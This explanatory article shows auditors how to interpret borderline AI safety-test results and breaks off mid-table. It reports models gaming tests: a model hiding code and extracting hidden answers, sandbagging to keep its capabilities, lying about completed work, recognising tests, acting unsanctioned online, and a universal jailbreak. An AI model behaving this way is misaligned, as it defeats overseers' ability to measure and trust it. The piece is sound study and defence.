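# How auditors should treat ambiguous or partly passing AI safety-test results

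## What the auditor has to decide

AI safety testing measures whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or whether its protections hold when someone tries to misuse it. The tester gives the system tasks or requests, grades the responses and summarizes the grades as a number, such as the share of hacking exercises it solved or the share of dangerous requests it answered. Developers compare this number with a limit before they release a model. Auditors, who check developers' safety claims from outside, make the same comparison.

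Comparing a test result with the limit often doesn't settle whether the model passed. The number may be so close to the limit that chance could have put it on either side, or the tester may discover afterwards that the model had been trained on the questions. A result is *ambiguous* if a careful reader could take the evidence as showing either a pass or a fail. In a *partial pass*, the developer clearly meets some requirements and clearly misses others, so the only dispute is over what the auditor should do. Laboratories that test athletes' samples and officials who judge bids for public contracts have long had written rules for such cases, but AI auditors have very few.

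### What a test produces, and who runs it

An *evaluation* is a single test or measurement of an AI system. The simplest are multiple-choice questions. The most complex are long tasks that the model works through inside a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. Another language model often grades automated evaluations, according to the July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A score therefore depends on the harness and the grader as well as the model.

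A test result also reflects the tester's skill. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. The Network warns that without enough elicitation, evaluators can miss capabilities that a model has but does not display under its default settings.

Developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers all run such tests, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. Developers have the best access and the strongest interest in a good result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio among the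 founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. The forum has drawn up a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which an outside evaluator should agree to work.

What counts as a good result depends on the kind of test. A *capability test* measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, so a low score is reassuring. A *safeguard test* measures whether protections stop harmful behaviour, so a low number of failures is reassuring. In both cases, a careless test tends to produce the reassuring result, because poor prompts lower the capability score and clumsy attacks get past few safeguards. The model itself may add to the problem by *sandbagging*, or underperforming during safety tests. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter for evaluation researchers, this year's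 International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to do this.

### Six harmful answers in two hundred

In an invented case, a developer claims that its chat model refuses dangerous requests. The developer and an auditor agree beforehand on a safeguard test of 200 such requests and a limit of 5% harmful answers. The auditor runs the test and counts 6 harmful answers.

Six in 200 is 3%, and the limit would have allowed ten. But the developer's claim covers all the requests of this kind that users might send, and the 200 are only a sample. If the sample were random and independent, a system with a true rate of exactly 5% would still give six or fewer harmful answers about one time in eight. A system with a true rate of 6%, which breaks the limit, would do so about one time in 24. Whether these odds are good enough for a pass depends on how bad the consequences of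 a wrong pass would be.

So far the only problem is imprecision. The test worked as intended but was too small to show with confidence which side of the limit the rate is on. If the auditor had sent 2,000 requests and counted 60 harmful answers, the observed rate would still have been 3%, but chance would no longer be a serious explanation for it. An auditor with only the smaller test needs either more data or a *decision rule*, fixed before the test, that turns a measured result and its uncertainty into a verdict.

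Suppose the auditor reads the transcripts and finds that the automatic grader marked several answers as refusals because they opened with an apology, although useful instructions followed. Or suppose the developer supplied a version with stricter filters than the public gets. The doubt is then about validity, meaning whether the test measured what it was meant to measure. Sending 1,800 more requests would only make the wrong number more precise. The auditor has to find the cause first, and until then the 3% supports neither a pass nor a fail.

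A system can also meet some of the agreed criteria and fail others. Suppose it passes the larger test, with 60 harmful answers in 2,000, and the auditor is satisfied that the grader was sound and the right version was tested. The criteria also require the developer to review flagged conversations within a day, but its records show that it takes a week. The auditor has nothing left to measure and must judge how serious the gap is and whether approval can stand while the developer closes it. Certification bodies make this kind of judgement by grading failures as major or minor.

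An auditor who mistakes a faulty grader for bad luck will rerun the test with the same fault. Mistaking bad luck for a fault is perhaps worse, because the auditor then starts looking for reasons to discard inconvenient answers, and the developer has an incentive to supply them.

### What an audit adds

An *audit* is an independent check of a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. Evaluations are part of its evidence, alongside documents, logs and interviews. Brundage and colleagues give frontier AI auditing a definition with two halves. An outside party verifies what a developer claims about safety and security, and it also measures the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both halves rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best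 available. (They use "evaluation" in a wider sense than a single test, to cover any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it.)

The difference matters because a developer can pass a test and still deserve to fail the audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases where an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. A company may run internal research models with broader permissions than its public product, while the auditor examines only the product. Or the company may relax a filter threshold or change a safety classifier after the test, so that the result describes a configuration no longer in use. The 3% in the invented case applies to one configuration, and an audit report that gives the figure without naming that configuration can lead readers to make the same error.

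How much an auditor can find out depends on access and time. The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor can see | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mainly one system, through its programming interface, with safety classifiers on or off; a limited set of internal information | Achievable, with early pilots done |
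| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems in greater depth; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff across several functions | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internals; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Systems, computing hardware and governance, fully enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

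Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The level of an audit affects which unclear results the auditor can resolve, though the paper does not spell this out. At AAL-1 the auditor can run private test suites and switch off the safety classifiers to see how many of the refusals come from them. At AAL-2 the auditor can also rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations, use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one the public uses. In the invented case, an AAL-2 auditor could therefore settle whether the developer had supplied a stricter version,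 while an AAL-1 auditor might have to leave the question open. According to the paper, audits at both levels may detect honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, so an auditor at either level who suspects fraud should not expect more of the same work to remove the suspicion.

### Where the duty to audit comes from

Until 2026, audits of frontier developers were mostly arranged by private agreement. On 6 July that year, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the first US law to require annual independent audits of these companies' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 1 January 2028, the audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. As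 National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* interprets the law, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full reports, and the public gets redacted summaries. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for a later one.

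Under this law, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its safety framework, according to the National Law Review. The developer writes that framework itself, including, as Hunton explains, the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If a developer writes "no more than 5% harmful answers" and nothing about sample size or uncertainty, the auditor has a limit but no rule for applying it.

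California instead regulates the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. Both define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before carrying out such an audit in California. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of government-designated "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out, although an audit can help reduce the company's liability for harm.

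AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, within the past twelve months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. It also requires them to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. This last duty may matter most for a borderline verdict, because a later reader can check how the auditor reached it. On 18 September an executive order brought some of the deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year, and Mondaq adds that the order contemplates placing verification organizations on site at frontier companies.

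OpenAI backed both California bills, Xinhua reports, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing system before national and international standards had settled. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes that a separate California law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots.

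In late September the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed what Mondaq calls a vision of self-regulation over government oversight. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord they signed covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

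The European Union comes closer to addressing how much a test result is worth. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, as the Network records in a footnote. External validity means that results from test conditions hold in real use. These requirements give an auditor grounds to reject a badly made test, but they don't help the auditor decide what to conclude from a well-made test with a result of 3% against a limit of 5%.

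### The missing guidance

The duties in Illinois and California concern who audits, how often and who sees the report, so auditors have to look to professional guidance on how to interpret a result. The obvious place to look is the Network's best-practice document, which its members wrote for third-party evaluators. It covers defining what to measure, choosing an existing test, and designing, running and debugging the protocol, but it expressly excludes the interpretation of results.

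The document also excludes safeguard tests, including automated tests of whether a model refuses, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The 200 requests therefore fall outside it, both because they form a refusal test and because the difficulty arises only after the results are counted. The Network set out to cover one common kind of evaluation, largely of capabilities, and some of its advice prevents doubts from arising, such as defining precisely and in advance what the test is to measure. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* suggests that the practices can make results easier to interpret, which seems right. A clean protocol removes doubts about validity, but it doesn't make the result from a small sample more precise. More documents should follow, but UK AISI, the British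 institute, expects the next ones to give particular attention to models that act as agents.

*Audit Cards* (2025) observes that research on evaluations has concentrated on technical methods and offers little guidance on reporting procedures and context. Its survey of existing reports found that most leave out basic information such as the auditor's conflicts of interest.

The broadest attempt at common rules is Evals-Consensus, which uses the Delphi method: experts answer questions in rounds, revising their answers after seeing what the others said. According to the February digest, the project follows a pre-registered protocol and includes participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. It appears to be the Delphi study mentioned in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), in which experts received a systematic review of evaluation practices as material for developing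 consensus standards. By June the project had published its first guidance, with a public statement of support signed by individuals and organisations worldwide. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, according to the summary in *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

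A rule for borderline results would belong under the heading "Using", which is probably the hardest one to agree on. Better documentation requires some effort from a laboratory, an auditor or a regulator, but not much else. A strict rule for borderline results would delay releases of safe systems, and a lenient one would let through some unsafe systems, so the people who would have to agree on the rule stand to lose different things.

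## Finding out why a result is unclear

Evaluators have no agreed rule for unclear results, but they know a good deal about what causes them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five hazards that evaluators should look for in every assessment: reward hacking (earning credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task), refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging. Sampling noise, grader error, weak elicitation and *evaluation awareness* (a model's recognition that it is being tested) can also make a result unclear.

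| Cause | Score on a capability test | Failures counted in a safeguard test | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Higher or lower | Higher or lower | More data |
| Grader error | Higher or lower | Higher or lower | Repair the grader and regrade |
| Broken tasks | Usually lower | Higher or lower | Repair or remove the tasks |
| Contamination | Higher | Lower, if training covered the same requests | New private tasks; a question to the developer |
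| Refusals | Lower | Refusals are what the test counts | A version without safeguards, from the developer |
| Reward hacking | Higher | Seldom relevant | Close the loophole and rerun |
| Weak elicitation | Lower | Lower | A better harness and a larger budget |
| Sandbagging | Lower | Seldom relevant | No reliable one |
| Evaluation awareness | Lower, if it leads to sandbagging | Lower | No reliable one |

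Knowing whether a score is likely to be too high or too low narrows the list of possible causes. If a model scores low on a test of hacking skill, for example, the auditor should check for refusals, weak elicitation and sandbagging, all of which can lower scores. Contamination and reward hacking raise scores, so they can't explain a low one, but the auditor should check for them after a high score. This method fails when a test has two faults that push the score in opposite directions, as sometimes happens.

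### Noise, graders and broken tasks

Sampling noise is the only cause in the table that more data can resolve, and it has to be the right type of data. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises running several trials per item to measure this variation. It persists even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. But extra trials on the same items don't show how the model would have done on different ones.

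The *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluator METR, shows why this matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR hires skilled professionals to do software tasks and, for most tasks, defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to predict the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

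GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR would probably have learned nothing new from a seventh attempt at the two-thirds of tasks with consistent results. To narrow the estimate, METR would need more tasks of similar length, which are expensive to make.

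The resulting intervals are wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Any limit inside that range would have produced an ambiguous result even if nothing was wrong with the test. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite, the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. This is some evidence that the intervals were wide enough, but not a strong test, because METR built the new suite by expanding the old one.

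Grader error is easier to fix, and it can change the result a lot when the behaviour being tested is rare. In the invented safeguard test, the grader flagged six of 200 answers as harmful. If it catches only 60% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the real number is about ten, which puts the system at the 5% limit. If it instead catches every harmful answer but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, about four of the six are false alarms and the real number is about two. In general, if the grader flags a share *r* of all answers, catches a share *s* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the corrected rate is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

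To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to grade some of the same answers as the grader. The Network recommends that evaluators validate a language-model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. A random sample of 50 answers would contain only two or three harmful ones even at the 5% limit, too few to estimate *s* well. The auditor can read every answer if there are 200, but with 20,000 should read everything the grader flagged and a large sample of what it passed. If the evaluator has kept full logs, as the Network advises, the auditor can regrade the old answers without running the model again.

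A task is broken if a capable model can't pass it, or if a model can pass it without the skill being tested. OpenAI's examples include wrong answer keys, missing files, unreliable tools and scoring that depends on details left out of the instructions. Auditors find these faults by reading transcripts, especially those from failed runs.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, each with automated tests that a correct solution should pass. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole set is flawed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed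 tests lower scores and exposure during training raises them, so a score in the middle could have come from almost any mixture of the two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI inspected the problems most likely to be faulty. An auditor who inspects only failed tasks will also get a skewed sample, finding tests that reject good solutions but missing those that accept bad ones. Removing the faulty tasks found this way can only raise the score. An auditor who repairs a test should therefore judge each task without knowing whether the model passed it.

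### Contamination and refusals

Contamination means that the tasks, their answers or close variants were in the model's training data, or that an agent can find them online during the test. A high score may then reflect memory or a web search. OpenAI suggests testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work on a solution. The auditor can also write new tasks of similar difficulty and compare the scores. A large drop on the new tasks points to contamination, though it could also mean the new tasks are harder than intended.

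The usual remedy for contamination is a private set of tasks. Auditors should also ask the developer about it early, since only the developer can search the training data. Contamination is more dangerous in a safeguard test because it makes the model look safer. A model trained to refuse the auditor's 200 requests may refuse all of them and still answer the same questions when they are reworded.

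Capability tests often score refusals as failures, which can understate what a model is able to do. Suppose a model gets 100 hacking tasks, refuses 30 and solves 35 of the other 70. Its recorded score is 35%, but its true score would be 65% if it could have solved every task it refused. Statistical analysis of the recorded answers cannot determine where the true score lies within that range. If the limit is 50%, the refusals alone make the result ambiguous. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals compromised, which at least lets a reader work out the range.

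Keyword searches find plain refusals, but finding subtle ones, such as a half-hearted attempt, takes a human reader or a second model with a good rubric. The Network concedes that evaluators have no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. Rewording prompts helps somewhat, but it works better to test a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, it received both the final model and what it called a "railfree" version.

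### When the model cheats

Of the possible causes, reward hacking has the best public numbers. METR looks for it in every time-horizon evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. OpenAI reports that the first count for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Such a large drop is plausible because so few tasks are that long that changing a handful of successes on the longest ones to failures greatly shifts the point where the success-rate curve crosses 50%.

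For GPT-5.6 Sol, the correction no longer produced a usable number. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

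| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are typical |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | An exploit shows the same ability as a solution |

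All three assumptions are weak. Counting an exploit as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting exploits as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

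The intervals in the table reflect chance variation within each treatment. Changing the treatment moves the estimate more than twentyfold, and more runs of the same tasks would not show which treatment is right. The auditor needs a version of the test with the bugs fixed and the rules of each task spelled out. METR believes the wording of both the harness prompts and the task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

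Counting cheating as failure lowers the score in a capability test, so an auditor who adopts 11.3 hours to be strict about cheating has chosen the figure most favourable to release. Some of the cheating is also evidence of the skill under test, since extracting hidden source code is similar to what a hacker does. But reviewers may have missed some cheating, in which case even 11.3 hours is too high as a measure of honest work.

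METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That seems reasonable when the threshold is far away. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claims that the model also falls short of the lower "High" threshold, but METR's work is weaker support for that claim because its stated conclusion doesn't address "High". METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

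### When the test asks too little

Auditors can't tell from a low score alone whether elicitation was weak. The simplest check is to give the model more resources and see whether the score changes. When UK AISI raised the budget in simulated computer networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. According to the playbook, performance was still improving at the highest budget tested. Such a result is a lower bound on the model's ability, so it can show that the model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

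The harness can have the same effect. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, did better in OpenAI's own network exercises when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant context as an interaction grows longer. An evaluator without that feature would have measured a weaker model. OpenAI therefore asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This means using the tested company's software, but the recommendation tends to raise dangerous-capability scores, so it is hard to see it as self-serving. (Fair comparison between developers raises other questions about harnesses.)

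In a safeguard test, a weak attacker is the equivalent of weak elicitation. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It took six hours to develop, according to OpenAI's system card. The experts also used Codex to build a harness that carried the pattern across turns of the conversation. A tester with a list of crude prompts might have counted very few failures and passed the safeguards.

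More effort can distort a result. OpenAI points out that an unrealistic attack budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is, and the Network warns of prompts that fit the test items too closely. It advises tuning the prompts on one part of the items and taking the final score from another part, typically 20–30% of the total, that the evaluators haven't looked at. An auditor can check the records for this separation fairly quickly. If the developer tuned its prompts on the same items it reported, the auditor needs fresh items before relying on the score.

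### Correct answers from a model that suspects a test

Sandbagging is harder to detect than weak elicitation, because a model that hides a skill gives the same wrong answers as a model that lacks it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, compares a model's scores with and without an incentive to do badly. To create the incentive, the context indicates that a high score might lead the model's developers to remove the capability or block its release. A model that scores lower only when the incentive is present is probably sandbagging. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 underperformed to keep its capabilities so that it could pursue a long-term goal.

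GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's testing that didn't sandbag on any task in this family. OpenAI's system card gives Apollo's figures for a representative checkpoint, a saved version of the model close to the final one. The checkpoint answered every question correctly in a question-and-answer sandbagging test, both with and without an incentive to sandbag. In another test, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. On the scores alone, this is a clear pass.

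Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In the test with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. In some of these, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". The share was 0% in the counterfactual samples, which did not include the incentive.

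These results could mean that GPT-5.5 has no tendency to sandbag, or that it recognised a sandbagging test and answered correctly because it expected a wrong answer to count against it. Both explanations predict a score near 100%, so the auditor can't choose between them by looking at the score or running the test again. The 0% suggests that the model recognised the test from the incentive, which Apollo can't remove because the test depends on it.

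The other 48% of the samples, which showed no signs of awareness, are somewhat reassuring. If the 99.6% covers the same samples, the model was right in more than 99% of this group, even if all its errors fell there. That would nearly settle the question if models always wrote down their suspicions. But the Network cautions that a model may be aware without saying so, and measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open research problem. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. In work on earlier stages of training, Apollo Research describes reasoning so full of speculation about grading that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

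Fewer signs of test awareness are therefore not clearly good news. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have been worse at recognising tests or less inclined to mention them. METR has a similar worry about misbehaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated fairly openly, and said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less open cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

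Evaluation awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones. In the same round of tests, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. An auditor can't dismiss that finding, at least for that task, by saying the model may have suspected a test, because the suspicion would normally give it a reason to behave better.

There is no dependable remedy yet for good results that may reflect a model's awareness of being tested. Evaluators can make the tests more realistic and compare behaviour in samples with and without signs of awareness, and developers can give them access to the model's reasoning. Sometimes that isn't enough. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post that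 cites Anthropic's system card, says that one reason Apollo gave was the model's strong evaluation awareness. Declining was more informative than publishing a good score that Apollo could not interpret.

### The order of checks

An auditor with an unclear result should check the test first, then the model, then the developer's explanation. The test comes first mainly because its faults can look like the model's. In July 2026, a model appeared to break out of its test environment when it attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular, a security testing company. Irregular had told the model it had no internet access and then left the connection open by mistake, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

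To check the test, the auditor should first confirm which version of the model the evaluator used and whether the provider served it properly, since compressed weights or a wrong setting can degrade a model without any visible error. UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem, which no analysis of the results could have fixed. The auditor should then check the grader and the tasks. Calculating the interval for sampling noise is free, so the auditor can do it at any point, but they shouldn't pay for more data until these checks are complete.

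The auditor then examines the model, reading the transcripts for refusals, cheating and signs of awareness, and checking whether a larger budget still raises the score. A fault in the test doesn't always excuse the model's behavior. In another incident that July, UK AISI gave agents internet access for a hacking exercise without telling them explicitly how they could and could not use it. The institute accepted that this may have contributed to what followed, but still classed two of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions on the open internet as unsanctioned. An honest record would list both the gap in the instructions and the model's actions.

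The developer's explanation comes last because the developer wants a particular answer, and because an auditor who has heard a plausible explanation tends to read the transcripts as supporting it. The auditor may still need a version of the model without safeguards, the reasoning traces or a search of the training data at the start, and can request these without asking what the result means. Once the developer offers an explanation, the auditor should work out what it predicts about logs that neither side has examined, and then read those logs.

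## Decision rules: pass, fail and undecided

Once the auditor has repaired the test and read the transcripts, chance may be the only remaining reason to doubt a result. Measurement laboratories have the same problem when a reading falls near a limit. A laboratory that measures mercury in waste water can estimate the error in its reading but can't remove it, and its customer still wants to know whether the water meets the limit.

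### How laboratories decide near a limit

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to have a decision rule. ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains this requirement in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). A laboratory that issues a pass or fail verdict must define its rule, agree on it with the customer unless the specification already contains one, and document the risk of wrong verdicts. Its report must identify the rule and the results that the verdict covers. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before any measurements are taken, because the same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another.

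Most of these rules use two limits. The *tolerance limit* applies to the true value, which nobody can observe, and the *acceptance limit* applies to the reading. The distance between them is the guard band. Suppose waste water may contain at most 10 units of mercury and the laboratory's readings are accurate to within 1 unit. With a guard band of 1 unit, the laboratory passes only water that reads 9 or less. Without a guard band, water that reads exactly 10 passes, even though it could have a 50% chance of being over the limit. ILAC calls a rule with no guard band simple acceptance, or "shared risk".

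The guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces JCGM 106, a joint guide by the main international metrology bodies, distinguishes guarded acceptance from guarded rejection. Guarded acceptance makes the acceptance limit stricter than the tolerance limit, so fewer bad items pass. It is the usual practice in chemistry, according to IUPAC's *guard band*, an entry in the chemists' standard glossary. Metrologists call the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. IEC (2012) describes choosing the acceptance limit as a way to balance the two.

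Doping control uses guarded rejection. The World Anti-Doping Agency adds a margin to the permitted level, equal to 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty it accepts from a laboratory, so a reading barely over the permitted level doesn't count against the athlete. The margin protects whoever would suffer most from a mistake. An auditor deciding whether a dangerous model can be released should therefore use guarded acceptance. A regulator who wants to fine a developer under the Illinois law has a good argument for guarded rejection. Under these two rules, some results will justify neither a release nor a fine.

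For laboratory tests, ILAC reasons that whoever receives the verdict specifies the decision rule and so takes the risk of error. This reasoning fits AI audits poorly, because the developer may be the customer while the public bears much of the risk of a wrong pass. If the developer could agree the rule with its auditor, it could choose simple acceptance and leave other people to share the risk. The rule therefore belongs in regulation, or at least in a safety framework that the developer publishes before the test.

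The joint guide also assumes the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. A guard band allows for scatter in the readings but can't correct for contamination of the test.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose something similar to a guard band. They advise developers and governments to build margins of safety into thresholds to allow for uncertainty in estimating and reducing risk. That uncertainty is mostly about how a model's abilities lead to harm, whereas an auditor's guard band covers uncertainty about the test score. An auditor should find out which uncertainty a threshold's margin covers, to avoid counting one twice or leaving the other out.

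### A system exactly on the limit

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, study approval decisions made without a guard band. They use a manufacturing index that compares the spread of a production process with the tolerances of the part. Factories often approve a process if the index, estimated from 20 to 50 parts, is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang prove that if the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows, because the estimate becomes equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. Measuring more parts makes the error smaller but doesn't make either outcome more likely than the other.

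The proof assumes that the process sits closer to one tolerance limit than to the other, because the index behaves irregularly when the process is perfectly centred. It also assumes that the errors in the sample mean and standard deviation become normally distributed as the sample grows. The first assumption does not apply to a count of harmful answers, and the error in a proportion also becomes normal in large samples, so the result carries over.

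In the invented safeguard test, the bare rule would be "no more than 10 harmful answers in 200". A system with a true rate of exactly 5% passes about 58% of the time. This is more than half mainly because a count of exactly ten is a pass. With 2,000 requests and a maximum of 100 harmful answers, the same system passes about 53% of the time. A system with a true rate of 6%, which is above the 5% limit, passes the 200-request test about one time in three.

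A larger sample helps when the system is near the limit but not on it. In Jiang and Yang's simulations with 32 parts, the bare threshold gave the wrong verdict more than 30% of the time for processes within 0.05 of the threshold. The width of this unreliable zone is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves the width.

They also resampled real measurements of 880 part dimensions. For about 8% of the dimensions, more than a fifth of the resamples reversed the verdict, so most dimensions were not close to the threshold. AI systems' results probably fall closer to it, because a developer that knows the threshold has a reason to stop improving its safeguards once it expects to pass. Jiang and Yang recommend a guard band that shrinks as the sample grows. With 32 parts, raising the threshold from 1.33 to about 1.62 cuts the chance of approving a process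 whose true value is exactly 1.33 from about 50% to about 5%.

### Three verdicts from one count

A rule with a guard band on one side still allows only two verdicts. Under a rule with three verdicts, the auditor calculates a confidence interval, which is a range of true rates compatible with the result, and compares it with the limit. The system passes if the upper bound is below the limit and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided.

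For counts, the standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the test gives k harmful answers in n requests, the upper bound is the true rate p at which k or fewer harmful answers would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.025, summed over i from 0 to k.

The lower bound is the true rate at which k or more harmful answers would occur only 2.5% of the time. The two bounds form a 95% interval. These are the results for three possible outcomes of the 200-request test with its 5% limit.

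| Harmful answers in 200 | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% | Pass |
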